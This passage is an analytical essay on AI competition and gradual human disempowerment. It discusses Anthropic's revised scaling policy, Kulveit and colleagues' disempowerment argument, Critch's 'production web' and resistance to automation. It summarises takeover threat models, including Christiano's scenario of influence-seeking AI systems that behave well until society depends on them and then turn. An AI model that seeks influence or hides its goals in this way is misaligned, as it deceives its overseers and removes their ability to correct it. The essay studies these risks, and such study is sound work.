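GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic promised in 2023 to stop developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate protections in place before they reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, dropped that unconditional promise. Anthropic reasoned that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

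In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders saw Anthropic's decision as a broken promise, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything. The decision is fairly strong evidence that competition weakens precautions, because Anthropic had presented itself as unusually cautious and gave competition as a reason.

Competition was only part of the explanation. In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) said that its test results were often unclear. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not show that the risk was low. Longer studies had not shown that the risk was high, and by the time researchers finished them, more powerful models were available. Anthropic added that governments had acted slowly and that it might be unable to provide the strongest security without their help.

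Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. If it is clearly ahead, it will delay until it can show that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all its leading competitors can show that they have contained the risk, it will delay until it does at least as well. A cautious player in a Stag Hunt would make similar promises. But Anthropic's promises apply only when it has strong evidence about its competitors, and it decides whether the evidence is strong enough. It can also change the policy, and it lists three further versions between April and May 2026.

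Other evidence suggests that competition leaves room for restraint. Within months of Anthropic's original policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, which Anthropic counts as a success for the "race to the top" it hoped for. OpenAI briefly paused work on its most capable models in September 2026 without waiting for its rivals to do the same. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on capability, and on 4 December Kaplan offered to collaborate, although he rejected the metric they suggested.

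These offers make sense for companies in either a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt, so we cannot infer from them which game the companies are playing. A company also gives up little by making an offer until the parties settle how to enforce an agreement.

### Losing power without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues start from the question of why institutions serve people at all. Their argument for gradual disempowerment has six steps:

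1. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People influence them through deliberate acts such as voting, and also because they need human labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence will weaken.
4. Where an institution already rewards harmful behaviour, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
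5. Trouble spreads between institutions, as when a company uses its profits to change the law.
6. If they all drift away from human interests together, people will become unable to command resources or influence outcomes.

People matter to the economy as workers and as customers. In the United States, workers receive about 60 percent of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output. Cafés sell coffee to customers who can pay for it, mostly because they work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people with more complex ones. AI might take over the complex tasks too. People may stop training for a profession before AI can do it, which makes replacement more likely.

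In *culture*, ideas have needed people to spread them. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their communities failed. If AI systems write, recommend and read much of what circulates, a harmful ideology might survive even if its followers' communities fail. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared its strange replies, which entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models can now imitate Sydney from a few lines of instructions. The harm was small, but the personality spread partly because models reproduce it easily.

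A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can all resist if it treats them badly. Governments that rely on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and often listen to them less. A government that taxed AI companies and used machines as police could depend on its citizens even less.

Attempts to repair one institution can put more strain on another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, it helps people as customers but weakens them politically, because they now depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depends on them for revenue.

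Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people may be richer than ever while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they struggle to obtain necessities. Only the absolute kind would threaten extinction, but the relative kind could also be an existential catastrophe if it were drastic and permanent.

Institutions plausibly serve people because they need them, but the comparison with oil states supports this only modestly. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, but its citizens had firm political rights before the oil money arrived, and they still did most of the country's work. The example suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government no longer needs its citizens' taxes, though it can't show what happens when the government no longer needs their labour either.

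In August 2026 the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement. In October the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total employment there.

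Neither result is strong evidence for or against disempowerment. Young people may lose jobs without losing political influence, and workers could be replaced rapidly later even if employment figures are good now. In one simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise early in automation and then collapse before it is complete.

### What other accounts add

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how people could lose control of institutions that appear to be working. AI makes it easier to pursue goals that people can measure, and the measures gradually stop reflecting what people wanted. For example, police might reduce reported crime by discouraging complaints. An investor might own shares in increasingly profitable companies but have no real influence because his advisers manipulate him into thinking he has some.

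Christiano also connects this slow decline to a sudden one. Training may produce systems that seek influence, and these would behave well as long as doing so gained them more influence. Their incentives would change once society depended too heavily on automation to recover from a widespread failure. A war or cyberattack might then set off many failures at once. If people had dealt promptly with every small accident, they might never have seen a medium-sized one that could have warned them.

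Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) attributes the danger to a process that continues no matter who carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it doesn't matter who leads.

Critch's main story concerns a "production web" of companies that automate their management, outcompete those that don't, and begin to trade mostly with one another. They sell people cheap, excellent goods, so nobody can show a court that they do harm. Eventually they use up farmland, water or oxygen. In some versions companies automate engineers before managers, or banks automate to keep up, but the result is the same. Correcting one company would therefore not help much if another took its place.

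The story may rely on misaligned AI more than it appears to. If each company's AI really served its shareholders, it would not destroy the air they breathe. One possible answer is that each board tells its AI to consult it less often, because consultation slows the company down, even though each board wishes the others would stop doing this. The AI systems obey, and each company's actions move a little further from what its board would have chosen. That explains a gradual loss of control better than it explains extinction. People who could see the air becoming unbreathable would have a very strong reason to agree on a halt, and aligned AI systems could help them enforce it.

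Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's later estimate of a 50 percent chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that leads to human extinction. This is a personal judgement, and much higher than the production web alone can justify.

In Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk scenario, AI brings manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic instability and violations of rights, none of which has to be catastrophic on its own. Together they weaken society until a shock it could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse. It is harder to explain why this collapse would be permanent than why gradual disempowerment would be, because a collapse might also destroy the AI systems that held people back, leaving survivors free to rebuild.

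### Resistance

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse, whereas real societies push back. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Unions in creative industries have already gone on strike over AI. The skilled professionals whom AI now threatens may be better at organising than earlier workers.

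Jedlička also doubts that people everywhere would lose power in the same way. The European Union has strong traditions of worker protection, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control of the economy. He adds that people may act before advanced AI arrives. The expectation of such AI could cause an upheaval large enough to redirect or even stop its development, which he calls a "social singularity". Predicting disempowerment could therefore help prevent it.

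These are good reasons to reject the idea that gradual disempowerment is inevitable, but weaker reasons to expect resistance to succeed. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. Conflict could also lead governments to automate their armies and police sooner.

Workers have the most power before AI can replace them, because a strike hurts an employer who needs the strikers. If the change is gradual, they might not act until that power has gone. A country that restricted AI early could also fall behind its rivals, unless they agreed to similar restrictions.

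### Ownership, votes and loyal assistants

People might not need jobs if they own the machines. If AI made the world economy a hundred times larger, 1 percent of its output would equal everything the world produces today. Land would still be scarce, but if the extra output included enough food and housing, owners or governments could support everyone without slowing growth much.

Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's argument against relying on ownership, which is that England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution with great wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example is good evidence that owners can lose relative power, but it does not show that owners who fall behind become destitute, since many aristocrats remained rich. A more basic worry is that owners need courts and police to protect their property, and would depend on machines if machines did that work.

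Voting rights could protect people who own nothing. Retired people, for example, keep political influence without working because they vote in large numbers and politicians are wary of cutting their pensions. But they live among workers who expect to retire one day, and human officials count their votes and carry out the laws they support. If almost nobody worked, a majority could still vote for what it wanted, but it would need AI systems to carry out the decision faithfully.

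People could also have loyal AI assistants that read every contract and proposed law, warn them about manipulation, and negotiate for them. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing such assistants. It seems odd that billions of people with brilliant, loyal advisers would lose everything. This may be the most serious objection to gradual disempowerment, because it relies on the same abilities that make AI threatening.

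Advice that is good for each person may not help the group. If managers deciding whether to automate face a Prisoner's Dilemma, a loyal AI assistant would tell each manager to automate, because that is her best choice whatever her rivals do. To avoid this outcome, the assistants would have to arrange an agreement that all the managers preferred, with some way to detect violations. AI might make such agreements much easier to negotiate and monitor, but it would also increase the rewards for breaking them. Nobody has good evidence about which effect will be larger, and the answer could determine whether aligned AI is enough to prevent gradual disempowerment.

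### Whether corporations are already superintelligent

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in a 2017 essay that the AI people fear resembles a modern business. Elon Musk had imagined an AI told to pick strawberries that ended up covering the world with strawberry fields. Chiang observed that companies already pursue growth just as single-mindedly, and suggested that technology executives were imagining AI that behaves like their own firms. In a stronger version of the comparison, corporations and markets are already superintelligent, opaque and misaligned. If so, the fact that people have survived them might be reassuring about AI.

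The charge of misalignment has the most support. Kulveit and colleagues cite Leggett, who describes corporations as machines that enforce "a singleness of purpose". He argues that where the law is weak, corporations may have a legal duty to harm people if that benefits shareholders. For decades, tobacco companies used their money to influence public attitudes and government policy.

Corporations are *opaque* to outsiders, but less so than neural networks. A court can order a company to hand over its emails and make its managers explain them under oath. Researchers have no equally good way to find out why a neural network made a decision.

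Markets are not *superintelligent* in Bostrom's sense. A large company can design an airliner that no engineer could design alone, but this advantage does not extend to every kind of thinking. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who discussed their moves and voted on them. Markets combine information from even more people, but they do not plan or reason about most of the questions that a superintelligence could answer.

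We can therefore learn little from the comparison about what a superintelligent system would do. It is more useful for testing whether dependence on people makes misaligned organisations safe. The history of the British East India Company suggests that this dependence gives only partial protection. The company conquered much of India with an army of mostly Indian soldiers, so needing local people did not stop it from ruling them. Many of those soldiers rebelled in 1857, and the British government took over the company's territories the following year. Indians remained under foreign rule until 1947, though their rulers' dependence on them helped keep their disempowerment from becoming permanent.

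Corporations also face rivals and governments, and they act at human speed. If a company's managers take months to agree on a plan, others have months to respond. In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue that such delays have allowed societies with inconsistent values and institutions to avoid collapse. They fear that very capable AI would remove this margin for error.

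If these are the reasons corporations have not destroyed or permanently disempowered humanity, their record is only weak evidence that companies run by AI would be safe. Such companies could act much faster and would need few human employees. Governments could still restrain them, but only if the governments had not become equally dependent on AI.

### Competition without advanced AI, and advanced AI without competition

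Market dynamics do not seem sufficient for an existential catastrophe without advanced AI or another very powerful technology. Markets have contributed to wars, famines and climate change, but for centuries they have depended on people to produce and buy things. Jedlička rightly warns against survivorship bias here, since nobody would be left to study a civilisation that competition had wiped out. A more direct reason is that a company that killed or impoverished everyone would lose its workers and customers, and no company could yet replace them.

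Market dynamics could be enough to permanently disempower people if AI were better and cheaper than people at nearly all work and people also failed to coordinate. The AI would not have to seek power, and no single system would have to be superintelligent. Competition is therefore a more independent source of danger than opacity or alignment difficulty, but it still depends on highly capable AI.

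Removing competition would not make a misaligned superintelligence safe. In the race model, teams without enmity choose complete safety, but only because the model assumes that they know how to achieve it. If the best available methods instead gave a safety level of 0.7, and racing teams took half the possible precautions, their safety level would be 0.35 and the chance of disaster would be 65 percent. Without a race, the chance would fall to 30 percent, and the remaining risk would exist because people don't know how to align the system.

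A single project with no rivals could spend years reducing that ignorance. If it raised the achievable safety level from 0.7 to 0.95 before finishing its AI, the chance of disaster would fall to 5 percent. But its leaders would have to use the time well, and they might still release the system too early out of curiosity, ambition or misplaced confidence. If a misaligned superintelligence could already take over, ending competition between companies would not change its goals or abilities. A monopoly would also leave no rival AI systems to help people resist the superintelligence, and could make it easier for the project's own leaders to seize power.
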